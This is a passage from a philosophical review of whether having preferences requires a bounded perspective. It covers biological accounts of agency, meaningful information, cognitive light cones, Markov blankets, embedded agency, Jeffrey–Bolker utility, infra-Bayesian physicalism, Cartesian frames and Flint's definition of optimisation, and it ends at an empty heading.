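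Natural selection is a poor test of whether preference requires a bounded perspective. It has no perspective and probably no preferences, as the constitutive claim would predict, but its lack of a stable ordering could explain the lack of preferences equally well. The courier firm's program is a better test because it consistently applies one explicit ordering and isn't located anywhere on the routes it compares. Most people would say that the preference for short routes belongs to the firm. If they are right, reliably serving a fixed ordering is not enough for having a preference. The program may have no preference because it lacks a point of view, or because it serves only its user's purpose and has none of its own, as Jonas thought of the torpedo.

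## Organisms as limited beings with something at stake, 2009 to 2024

If the courier firm's program picks bad routes, the firm loses money but nothing happens to the program. An animal that keeps taking bad routes to its food will starve. Hans Jonas thought this difference explains why living things have purposes of their own and torpedoes do not. An organism has to keep replacing its own material to exist, so some events are good or bad for it whatever anybody else wants. Several accounts published since 2009 develop this idea. They bear on whether preference requires limits because anything that can die lacks the power to guarantee its own future.

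### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, complained that most definitions of an agent rely on words such as "perceive", "act" and "goal", which need explaining just as much. They proposed three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

- **Individuality:** the system itself produces the distinction between it and its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system actively changes how it and its surroundings affect each other.
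- **Normativity:** it does this according to norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress because its chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together, and without the membrane most of them would soon stop. More generally, Barandiaran and colleagues look for a network of processes in which each one depends on another, supports another, and would run down without the others.

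For Barandiaran and colleagues, asymmetry requires only that an agent can change its relation to its surroundings at certain times. The agent need not supply the energy, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it. Most of the motion may not show whether someone is acting either. Someone diving into the sea and someone falling off a cliff move in much the same way on the way down, but the diver's own muscles began the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admitted that what counts as a change in this relation is often up to whoever builds the model.

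A Parkinson's patient's tremors come from the patient's own body, but they are not actions because they don't follow any of the patient's norms. When a cat warms her kitten, the need for warmth is the kitten's own norm, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

The bacterium also has a perspective, though a very limited one. An observer sees it climb a sugar gradient in three-dimensional space, but the bacterium detects only one quantity rising and falling as it swims, and has no access to its own movement through space. Animals with better memories and senses can have richer perspectives. Honeybees, for example, may find their way back to the hive by moving so that they see a remembered sequence of views again. On this account, an agent's perspective depends on its body and how it moves, and may leave out much of what an observer's map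 of the same surroundings contains.

### Information that matters for survival

A thermometer carries information about a room, but the information means nothing to the thermometer. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) set out to define information that is meaningful to the system that has it. One common approach is to ask whether the information helps the system reach a goal, but someone outside the system has to specify the goal. Another is to ask why natural selection favoured a trait, which leaves out anything that did not evolve.

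Their own definition compares what happens to a system with what would happen if someone scrambled its correlations with its surroundings. "Viability" is the degree to which the system still exists at some chosen later time:

value of information = viability without scrambling − viability after scrambling

Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly measure viability by low entropy, which means that the system's state is fairly predictable. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium, so if the atoms could be in almost any arrangement, the bacterium is almost certainly dead. They also discuss a simpler measure, the probability that the system is in a state where it can maintain itself.

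Suppose a jay has hidden its winter food in one of two equally likely places and has time to search only one. Its chance of surviving the winter is 0.9 if it finds the food and 0.2 if it doesn't.

1. With its memory intact, the jay goes to the right place and survives with probability 0.9.
2. Scrambling gives the jay the memory of another jay picked at random, which is right half the time.
3. The probability of survival is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.
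4. The value of the information is 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35.

The jay's memory contains one bit of information about where the food is, and that bit is meaningful. If the jay also remembers the pattern of leaves on the ground, but this doesn't affect its survival, that information is meaningless by the definition. Information can also be harmful. A jay that always flew to the wrong place would survive with probability 0.2, so scrambling its information would improve its chances, and the information's value would be −0.35. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative values like this to account for systems that misrepresent the world.

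In their simulation, food is at one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to about 2.32 bits of information. But it can reach food in any of the three middle places without moving, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them, and only about 1.37 bits affect its survival. The definition therefore identifies something like a point of view, a set of distinctions that matter to one particular system, without any assumption about what the system thinks or feels.

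The definition requires a limit on power but not on knowledge. An all-knowing jay that could still starve would have plenty of meaningful information. An indestructible being would survive with probability 1 whether or not anyone scrambled what it knew, so its information would have no value to it. Such a being might still have preferences, because it might care about something other than its own survival.

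Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggested that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of meaningful information. They wanted this to depend on the system and not on the scientist studying it, but they only partly succeeded, because the scientist still chooses how to measure viability, where the system ends, how long to follow it and which starting conditions to consider. They proposed looking for the boundaries, timescales and starting conditions that give the most meaningful information. This might let a computer find agents automatically, but they left it for future work.

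### How far a self's goals extend

Many organisms work towards more than their own survival. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin proposed comparing systems by the size of the goals they pursue. He defined a self's boundary as the most distant set of events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to regulate. He called the region inside this boundary a "cognitive light cone", after the region of space and time that light from an event can reach.

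A tick responds to what is right next to it and remembers very little. A dog has a good memory but, according to Levin, cannot care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. In an example from *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), a bacterium keeps track of the sugar around it, while a person may try to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) makes clear that the distances refer to goals and not to the range of the senses, so an astronomer does not get a larger cone by buying a better telescope.

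Levin applied the idea to the cells of a body. When researchers rearranged the faces of tadpoles, the eyes and jaws moved along unusual paths until the face was largely normal, and then stopped. A single cell couldn't have the shape of a face as its goal, so Levin attributed that goal to the cells as a group, linked by electrical and other signals. In cancer, a cell disconnects from this network and treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. Levin held that the cancer cell's self has shrunk from the whole body to one cell, and that the cell is no more selfish than a healthy one.

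Experiments support part of this account. Researchers made pigment cells spread like a cancer in genetically normal tadpoles by changing the voltage of certain cells. The opposite change prevented tumours that human cancer genes would normally have caused. The experiments tested whether electrical signals affect cancer, but did not measure the size of any goal. Levin called his scheme "semi-quantitative", and his diagrams of the tick, the dog and the human are rough sketches.

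*Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* (2024) measured cones in a simulation, taking a virtual cell's cone to be the farthest distance the cell could use as a target for its later activity. This distance initially increased when the cells could share stress with each other. The measurement is precise because the experimenters had written the rules the cells followed, which isn't possible for a real animal such as a dog. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, proposed a measure of efficiency instead. They divide the effort random search would need to reach a goal by the effort the organism needs, and take the base-10 logarithm. If random search would take 10,000 steps and an organism takes 100, the score is 2. Like Yudkowsky's optimisation power, the score depends on a baseline and doesn't measure how far away the goal is.

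Every self that Levin described is limited, but he set no upper limit on the size of a cone. He speculated about a being directly concerned with the welfare of a myriad of others. His scheme therefore measures how limited a self is, but it doesn't imply that an unlimited self would have no goals.

### Deciding what is relevant

An organism with a goal still has to work out which features of its surroundings bear on it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, call this the problem of relevance. They argue that limited beings face it because they live in a "large world", where clues are scarce and ambiguous and nobody has listed the possibilities in advance. A chess program operates in a "small world", because the rules define every position and every move. Jaeger and colleagues think that all algorithms are confined to small worlds, and that none can fully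 solve the problem of relevance. Their main argument is roughly:

1. A limited being cannot examine everything in a large world, so it needs shortcuts.
2. To choose a suitable shortcut, it must recognise what kind of problem it faces.
3. To recognise the problem, it must already have picked out the relevant features.
4. If it uses another procedure to pick them out, that procedure also needs a way to decide what to consider, and so on without end.
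5. So finding what is relevant cannot be a matter of following procedures all the way down.

Jaeger and colleagues think that what is relevant to an organism depends on its goals, and that its most basic goal is to keep existing. In a living cell, enzymes drive the reactions that produce more enzymes, and every part depends on others that it helps to maintain. If this activity stops, the cell dies. They conclude that motivation comes from being fragile and mortal, and that a thing that cannot perish, or at least be damaged, has no reason to act.

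The need to select what is relevant fits the explanatory claim. A being that could consider everything at once would not have to select, although only some facts would bear on its goals. The claim about mortality is a version of the constitutive claim. It needs a separate argument, because the regress shows only that limited beings have trouble deciding what to consider.

The regress is also a weak argument against algorithms. Jaeger and colleagues describe a bacterium's response to sugar as an evolved habit. The bacterium doesn't need to decide what to consider, because natural selection has already eliminated most bacteria that responded to the wrong things. If an inherited habit can stop the regress in a bacterium, a built-in or learned habit could stop it in a machine. Software agents now take loosely worded requests and work out which of thousands of files are relevant. Jaeger and colleagues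 could call this imitation because the request came from somebody else, but that objection concerns whose goal the software serves, not whether an algorithm can find what is relevant to that goal.

### Markov blankets

The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, suggests a mathematical way to find the boundary of a perspective. As Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, it starts from the assumption that living systems maintain suitable exchanges with their surroundings by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Roughly, this quantity is low when what a system senses fits what it implicitly expects.

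A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets statistically. For anyone who knows the state of the blanket, learning about one side provides no further information about the other:

P(inside and outside, given blanket) = P(inside, given blanket) × P(outside, given blanket)

For a bacterium, the blanket might consist of the receptors that detect sugar and the flagella that move the cell. The sugar outside affects the chemistry inside only through the receptors, and the chemistry affects the bacterium's position only through the flagella. The blanket looks like the edge of a bounded perspective because information about the world can reach the inside only through it.

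Markov blankets were originally a tool for reasoning about statistical models, and they occur in models of all kinds. Suppose that in a weather forecaster's model, air pressure over Ireland affects rain in Wales only through the wind over the Irish Sea. The wind is then a blanket between the two, but that is no reason to think Wales has a point of view. If the forecaster adds a second route from the pressure to the rain, the wind alone is no longer a blanket, even though the weather hasn't changed.

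Baltieri (2021), a co-author of the critique, summarised its central distinction as one between a "Pearl blanket", a modelling tool named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model of a bacterium does not show that the bacterium has a Friston blanket.

Other researchers disagreed about how far to take this criticism. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) replied in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that the two readings lie on a continuum. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argued that even if we accept Friston blankets, they do not do what the principle's supporters want them to do. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) pointed out that anything that learns from the effects of its own actions must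 represent its own boundary, and placed the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

Some blankets surely do correspond to real boundaries, such as a cell's membrane. But the membrane is the cell's boundary because of what it does to keep the cell going, and we would need to know this before deciding which of the many blankets in a model to take seriously. (Whether an observer can also read the inside as having beliefs about the outside is a separate question, which work on Bayesian readings of physical systems addresses.)

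### A tree, a flame, a missile and a thermostat

The accounts give different results for four simple cases. Most of the entries below apply an account to a case its authors did not discuss.

| Account | Tree | Candle flame | Guided missile | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conditions for agency | Meets them | Sustains itself but regulates nothing | Follows a norm from outside | Follows a norm from outside |
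| Information that matters for survival | Plenty | Almost none | Some, with negative value | None for the box on the wall |
| Cognitive light cone | Its own body, over many years | None | Miles, over seconds or minutes | One room, over minutes |
| Relevance for limited beings | Has goals of its own | Does not make its own parts | Has only its makers' purpose | Has only its makers' purpose |
| Markov blanket | In a suitable model | In a suitable model | In a suitable model | In a suitable model |

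The tree fits each of these accounts well. It repairs damage, grows towards light and makes its own parts. A tree that came into leaf at the wrong time of year would be more likely to die, so its information about the seasons has value. Flint, by contrast, did not count the tree as a goal-directed agent.

A candle flame is a hard case for the three conditions. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. These processes support each other and would stop if someone separated them. But when the wax runs low, the flame shrinks without doing anything to secure more. Hurricanes, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss, are similar. Hurricanes swapped between equally warm stretches of ocean would last about as long as before, so information about their particular surroundings has little value to them.

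Accurate information about an aircraft leads the missile to destroy itself sooner, so scrambling the information would prolong the missile's existence, at least until it ran out of fuel. This result is odd, because it makes a missile that works perfectly resemble the jay that always flies to the wrong place. Pacific salmon raise the same problem, since knowing the way back to the stream where they hatched leads them to breed and die there. One could treat the whole salmon population as the system, but then the information would have value for the population and not for the individual fish.

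For the thermostat, as in 1943, the result depends on where the observer draws the boundary. If the system is only the box on the wall, its information about the room has no value, because the box will last just as long if someone scrambles it. If the system includes the water pipes, the information does have value, because scrambling it could let the pipes freeze and burst. The three conditions exclude the heating system with either boundary, because the boiler, pipes and switch do not produce or repair one another.

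### Whether goals require self-maintenance

Functionalists hold that a state counts as a goal because of what it does in a system, such as setting a target for behaviour, whatever the system is made of. On this view, self-maintenance is neither necessary nor sufficient for having goals. Levin takes this approach to goals, which is why the missile and the thermostat have cognitive light cones in his account.

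A flame keeps itself going but has no goals, so self-maintenance isn't sufficient for having goals. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this, because they also require the system to regulate its relations with its surroundings. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026) claims more cautiously that the capacity to maintain itself makes something "at least a candidate" for goal-directedness.

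A harder case is a courier firm that deletes its program if the routes are poor. Scrambling the program's information about distances would now make it less likely to survive, so by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition that information has become valuable to it. But the program itself has not changed and need not contain any information about the threat, so it is hard to believe that the firm's new rule has given it preferences. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the program does not maintain itself, so its survival is still the firm's norm and not its own. This is a good reply, but it means that being at risk is not enough, and that the risk has to play the right part in how the system works.

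Hunger strikers risk their lives for goals they care about more, which suggests that self-maintenance isn't necessary either. But Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict self-maintenance to biological survival, and Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that their three conditions don't mention being alive. Habits and other patterns of behaviour can also sustain themselves, as when each cigarette strengthens the craving that leads to the next. Hunger strikers may be preserving a way of life or a sense of who they are, even while harming their bodies.

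The answer makes the theory more plausible but brings it closer to functionalism. If a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour is enough, a machine could have one without making or repairing its physical parts. Barandiaran and colleagues welcome this possibility and suggest using robots to study it. They would still exclude a machine that only follows a fixed rule imposed from outside, whereas a functionalist would ask whether the rule functions as a goal.

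*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) is about whether a whole has more agency than its parts, for example whether an animal has more than its cells. It draws no absolute line between agents and ordinary mechanisms. Wholes and parts can be compared in this way without deciding whether agency begins with life, but the comparison doesn't tell us whether a missile has a goal of its own.

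The claim that nothing matters to a being that cannot be harmed faces a further difficulty. Suppose a doctor made a woman indestructible and freed her from all bodily needs. She would presumably still want her children to do well. Jaeger and colleagues might reply that she can still suffer if her children don't. But if an unfulfilled wish counts as harm, anything whose preferences can go unfulfilled is vulnerable by definition, and its vulnerability cannot explain why it has preferences. They might say instead that her wishes are left over from when she could die. In that case, vulnerability explains how she came to have preferences, but she can keep them without it.

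## Preferences defined from the agent's own standpoint, 2018 to 2021

The woman the doctor made indestructible would still be part of the world, and her brain would be far too small to hold a complete picture of it. Demski and Garrabrant argued in *Embedded Agency* that the usual mathematical theories of rational choice leave this out, because they treat an agent as if it stood outside the world it acts on. Between 2018 and 2021, they and several other researchers tried to describe the beliefs, preferences and choices of an agent inside the world.

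### Agents outside and inside their world

*Embedded Agency* compares two imaginary agents. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the boundary between him and the game is clear. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Once he knows which game it is, he knows what any sequence of button presses would do. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

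Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. No screen or controller separates her from it, and her choice is just another fact about it. She is smaller than her surroundings and made of the same kind of material, so she can alter herself, and other things can alter her.

AIXI, a model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical version of Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer program could do AIXI's calculations, so AIXI can't be part of any environment it considers.

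AIXI has unlimited computing power but limited information and control. It must learn from observation which environment it is in, and it can affect that environment only through its actions. If seeking reward counts as having a preference, AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that preference requires limited computation. People who think a formula can't prefer anything will reject the example, but their objection applies equally to formulas with limited computing power.

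Some of the four bounds follow from being embedded, and others don't:

- **Memory and computation:** A detailed model of the whole world would have to include a detailed model of Emmy, which would already fill her head. She might instead know the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, which could be short enough to remember. But she would then be unable to work out most of what follows from them.
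- **Information:** Some facts depend on what Emmy predicts. In the paper's example, someone tries to map a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and build the road somewhere else. No map can be right, however clever the mapmaker. Nothing similar prevents Emmy from learning about a distant star.
- **Location:** Emmy is somewhere in the world, but being embedded makes her boundary less clear. If an exact copy of her is running elsewhere, she might think of herself as controlling one body or both.
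- **Power:** A small thing can have large effects, so being embedded sets no particular limit on Emmy's influence. But she is made of parts that something else could break.

Emmy also has trouble with choosing. Suppose she can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and knows that she will take the $10. The probability that she takes the $5 is then zero, so if she tries to calculate what she could expect after taking it, she has to divide by zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that does even worse:

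1. The program looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.
2. One such statement is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".
3. If this statement had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5. The statement would then be true, because logic counts any "if" statement as true when its first part is false, and "I take the $10" would be false.
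4. The program can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement.
5. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

This resembles the worry of Levi and Kapitan that people can't deliberate about what they already know they will do. But most people know they would take the $10 and can still say what would happen if they took the $5. So the example shows that certain methods of reasoning are faulty, not that an agent must be ignorant of its own choices.

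### Values for events instead of worlds

If an agent can't hold a complete description of the world in its head, it is natural to ask what its preferences are about. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argued against a view he called reductive utility, which has three parts:

- A rational agent's beliefs are about which complete physical world is the actual one, where a world might be a full list of the positions and movements of particles.
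- Its preferences come from a utility function that gives each of these worlds a number.
- A computer program could calculate that number, as accurately as anyone likes, from a description of the world.

Demski had met this view mostly in conversation and conceded that he might be attacking a straw man. He connected it with Nagel's view from nowhere. The view implies that someone who values beauty would need a utility function that could pick out beautiful things from a list of particles, but people don't seem to value things this way. They cared about their children before anyone knew about atoms, and learning about atoms didn't change that.

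Demski's alternative came from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory, values attach to events the agent can think about, such as "I go for a swim", and the agent never has to evaluate a complete world. The main requirement is that the values fit together. If events A and B can't both happen, then:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The value of "A or B" is thus an average of the two values, weighted by how likely each event is. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, used the example of a swim that might end in cramp. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 0.38 chance that she will swim without getting cramp, which she values at 10, and a 0.02 chance that she will swim and get cramp, which she values at −30. The value of swimming is then:

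(0.38 × 10 + 0.02 × −30) / (0.38 + 0.02) = 3.2 / 0.4 = 8

If staying at home is worth 5 to her, she prefers to swim. If she then hears that the water is very cold and changes the chances to 0.30 and 0.10, the value of swimming falls to (3 − 3) / 0.4 = 0, and she would rather stay at home.

The −30 is itself an average. If Ruth thinks that one cramp in a hundred leads to drowning, the −30 could come from a value of −10 for a cramp she survives and −2,010 for drowning. In Bolker's version of the theory, every event divides into more specific ones, so this averaging can go on forever. Broome pointed out that no event then has a value independent of the agent's beliefs about what is likely.

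The theory allows complete worlds but, as Demski stressed, doesn't need them. Broome explained it by treating each event as a set of possible worlds, although in Bolker's version no single world has a value of its own.

### The button that nobody may ever press

Demski's main argument against the third part of reductive utility, which concerns computer programs, uses the example of an agent with a button. Pressing the button is worth 10, however late the agent does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write each possible history as an endless row of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day.

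No program gives the right utility for every such history. To be right about the history that consists entirely of zeros, a program must stop and print −10 after reading a limited number of digits, say the first 1,000. If the agent instead presses the button on day 1,001, the right answer is 10. But the program will still print −10, because the first 1,000 digits are the same.

An agent can still have a sensible expectation about the button and revise it every day. In Demski's example, the agent initially thinks there is a 1/4 chance that it will press the button on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance that it never will. After one day without a press, the remaining chances are 1/4 for pressing it later and 1/2 for never pressing it. The averaging rule gives (1/4 × 10 + 1/2 × −10) / (3/4), or about −3.33. Later days work in the same way:

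| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

The agent never has to inspect an infinite history. Demski noted that it would press the button straight away, because pressing it guarantees 10.

The case is harder if waiting brings some benefit. Demski preferred to replace the Jeffrey–Bolker rules with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims whose truth one hasn't yet worked out. It lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit through bets. Such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually. Demski accepted that the agent's beliefs would be coherent, but thought the people who built it might well object.

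### A reply that keeps the utility function

A reviewer commenting under Demski's essay agreed that reductive utility has a problem with changing concepts. If a utility function is about particles, the agent has to rewrite it whenever physics replaces particles with something else. But the reviewer argued that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory only hints at a solution, because it doesn't specify what language the events are described in or how observations should change their values. An agent that valued "keeping the phlogiston in the wood" would get no help from the averaging rule when it learned that phlogiston doesn't exist.

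The review also questioned whether moving from worlds to events makes values computable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random by tossing coins, and if the program stops at step n, the agent presses the button on day n. We can calculate the chance that the agent has pressed the button by any given day by running the possible programs for that many steps. But the chance that the agent ever presses it is the chance that a random program ever stops, which is called Chaitin's constant and which no program can calculate to arbitrary precision. The expected utility of the situation is therefore uncomputable too.

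The example shows that attaching values to events doesn't always avoid the difficulty, though it worked for the simpler button. An agent could still keep a rough estimate of Chaitin's constant and improve it over time, without ever knowing how close the estimate was.

As an alternative, the review pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel had developed in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, explains that infra-Bayesianism was a response to one of Emmy's problems, that the true world may not be among the possibilities an agent can consider. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses need not give every event an exact probability, and the agent judges each option by the worst expected result its hypotheses allow. For example, if a bet pays 10 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent treats it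 as worth 3.

The physicalist version combines hypotheses about the physical world with hypotheses about the results of computations. The physical hypotheses can use different terms, such as particles or fields. An operation called the bridge transform works out, roughly, which computations the universe is running. The agent's utility function is about those computations, so it can stay the same when the agent's theory of physics changes. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the underlying philosophy as the view that something exists if the universe runs a particular computation anywhere, in any way. People who care about a wild valley, and not about any computation, would need to be persuaded that this captures what they want.

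*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* explains that, under the original theory, the agent can only act as if no event had negative value, so it can't treat the creation of suffering people as bad in itself. One of the theory's inventors, in a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers new definitions that remove the restriction.

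So an agent may be able to keep a utility function while its concepts change, but this requires a lot of new mathematics and a disputed view of what exists. Such an agent doesn't regard itself as special. It has the beliefs of a limited being, but its values need not refer to its own place in the world.

### Whether preferences have to depend on a standpoint

The button example shows that preferences can depend on a standpoint, but not that they must. The all-zero history has a definite utility, and a being that could take in an infinite history at once would see that it was −10. Only agents that read a limited number of digits need to rely on expectations, so the example supports the explanatory claim, but Leibniz's God could still rank complete universes directly.

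The averaging rule gives a better argument for the constitutive claim, that a being without limits could not have preferences. An all-knowing being gives every truth a probability of 1 and every falsehood a probability of 0. Suppose it knows that tomorrow will be dry. To find the value of rain, it would have to average the values of heavy rain and light rain. Both have probability 0, so the rule gives 0 divided by 0. Bolker's version of the theory excludes such a being because it gives every event that isn't contradictory a probability above 0. If the theory defined what a preference is, an all-knowing being could not have preferences.

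However, the rule exists to deal with ignorance. Ruth needs a single value for swimming because she doesn't know how the swim will turn out. A being that could consider every way for it to rain, in full detail, could rank them all without asking which was more likely. It would neither have nor need a single value for "rain". The Jeffrey–Bolker theory is therefore better understood as an account of the preferences of beings with limited information.

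The theory does give a reason to doubt the irrelevance claim, the view that limits affect only how well agents get what they prefer. News about the water reversed Ruth's preference between swimming and staying at home. A defender of the claim would say that her basic preferences, such as the one for not drowning, stayed the same. But if every event divides into more specific ones forever, and all their values depend on what she thinks is likely, she may have no basic preferences.

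This conclusion depends on Bolker's optional assumption that the dividing never ends. Broome thought complete possible worlds could plausibly be outcomes with value in their own right. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* keeps Jeffrey's rule but holds that an agent's utilities depend on "intrinsic" utilities as well as beliefs. On either view, Ruth could have preferences that no news about the water would change.

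### Agents as rows, environments as columns

Demski and Jeffrey were concerned with what an agent values. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, worked on what it can do. He wanted to add a first-person point of view to a list of possible worlds without assuming from the start that the agent has fixed inputs and outputs. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that says which world results from each combination. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather, the frame is:

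| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Carry the umbrella** | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| **Leave it at home** | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |

The agent controls a fact if some row makes it true whatever the environment does, and another row makes it false whatever the environment does. The walker therefore controls whether they have an umbrella but not whether it rains.

An agent observes a fact if its choice can depend on that fact. This means that for any two of its options, it also has an option that leads to the same world as the first whenever the fact is true and the same world as the second whenever it is false. This walker can't observe the rain, because the table has no row for "carry the umbrella only if it rains".

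If the walker looks outside first, the frame gains two rows, one for carrying the umbrella only in rain and one for carrying it only in sun. The walker now observes the weather and also controls whether having an umbrella matches it.

Garrabrant proved that an agent can't both control and observe the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose the walker controls whether they have an umbrella. Then in the rain column, one row gives them an umbrella and another doesn't. If they could also observe whether they have one, they would need an option that amounted to "if I have an umbrella, do what leads to having none, and if I have none, do what leads to having one". In the rain column, that option would give them an umbrella if and only if it didn't, so it can't exist. The same argument works for any controlled fact in any column.

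The exception is a frame with no columns. Such a frame contains no worlds, so nothing can contradict a claim about what its agent does. If the agent has at least one option, it counts as controlling and observing everything. If it has no options, it controls nothing, because control requires at least one.

The result bears on the being that knows and controls everything. If it settles both the weather and the umbrella, its frame has four rows and one column, so it controls every fact that could have gone either way and observes none of them. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also describes the opposite case, a bystander with only one option, who controls nothing and counts as observing everything. The bystander may know nothing about the weather, but with only one option they trivially do the right thing in every condition.

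The theorem resembles a precise version of Mises's doubt that a being could be both all-knowing and all-powerful, but to "observe" a fact here means to be able to base a choice on it, not to know it. The being with four rows could know that it will rain because it has decided that it will, just as Hunt's teacher knows that the student will fail. The theorem therefore rules out a being that controls everything and also responds to something, but not one that controls everything and knows what it has chosen.

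A frame doesn't determine who has preferences. To represent preferences, someone has to add numbers to the table, as Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) did in *Cartesian Frames* for a driver choosing a route. The driver rates the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway at 5 in any weather. We can also swap the agent and the environment in any frame, which here makes the weather the agent and the driver its environment. The mathematics works just as well, but few people would say that the weather has preferences about roads. So having a point of view in Garrabrant's sense is not enough to have preferences.

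What an agent observes can also depend on how detailed the description of the world is. Suppose the description of each world includes whether the walker looked out of the window. Carrying the umbrella in rain after looking then leads to a different world from carrying it without looking. By the definition, the walker therefore no longer observes the rain, although only the description has changed. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a company can likewise appear as one agent at one level of description and as several departments at another.

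Somebody still has to divide the world into agent and environment to define a frame, and the frame assumes that the agent can choose freely. Garrabrant next tried to model how things depend on one another without assuming belief or agency at the start. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) discusses this framework. Flint had proposed studying optimisation without dividing agent from world.

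## Optimisation with no separate optimiser, 2020 to 2023

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint avoided the division between agent and environment that a Cartesian frame requires. He described a whole system at once, including both the things that change and whatever changes them. His definition relies on three ideas:

- The configuration space contains every state the system could be in.
- The target set contains the states the system tends towards.
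- The basin of attraction contains all the states from which it tends to get there, and is much larger than the target set.

An optimising system moves from anywhere in its basin to the target set, and still does so if something disturbs it on the way. A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system in its basin gives it a new starting point. But the condition suggests a practical test, which is to interfere with the system and see whether it recovers.

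### Overwriting a number

Flint's main example is a program that calculates the square root of two by looking for the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The slope of this expression is 4x(x² − 2), and the program keeps moving its estimate a short way downhill:

new x = x − step × 4x(x² − 2)

Suppose the step is 0.05 and the first estimate is 1. The slope there is −4, so the next estimate is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. After the third step, someone interrupts the program and overwrites its estimate with 2. The slope at 2 is 16, so the next estimate is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the program continues from there:

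| Step | Left alone | Overwritten after step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1.334 | 1.334 |
| 3 | 1.393 | 1.393, replaced by 2 |
| 4 | 1.410 | 1.200 |
| 5 | 1.413 | 1.334 |
| 6 | 1.414 | 1.393 |
| 7 | 1.414 | 1.410 |
| 8 | 1.414 | 1.413 |
| 9 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The interruption delays the answer but doesn't change it. (Flint's own program takes steps one-fiftieth the size and recovers in the same way, but more slowly.) Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed an important variable while they were running.

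Flint was wrong to think this program would recover from any number the computer can store. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program finds −√2 instead of √2. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately, and from 100 each step overshoots by more than the last. These failures don't undermine the definition, since Flint held that every basin of attraction is limited.

He described a building site in the same way, imagining a sealed chamber that contains builders, food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. The builders have plans and intentions, but the definition refers only to the tendency of the chamber's contents to end up as a house.

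### Robustness, duality and retargetability

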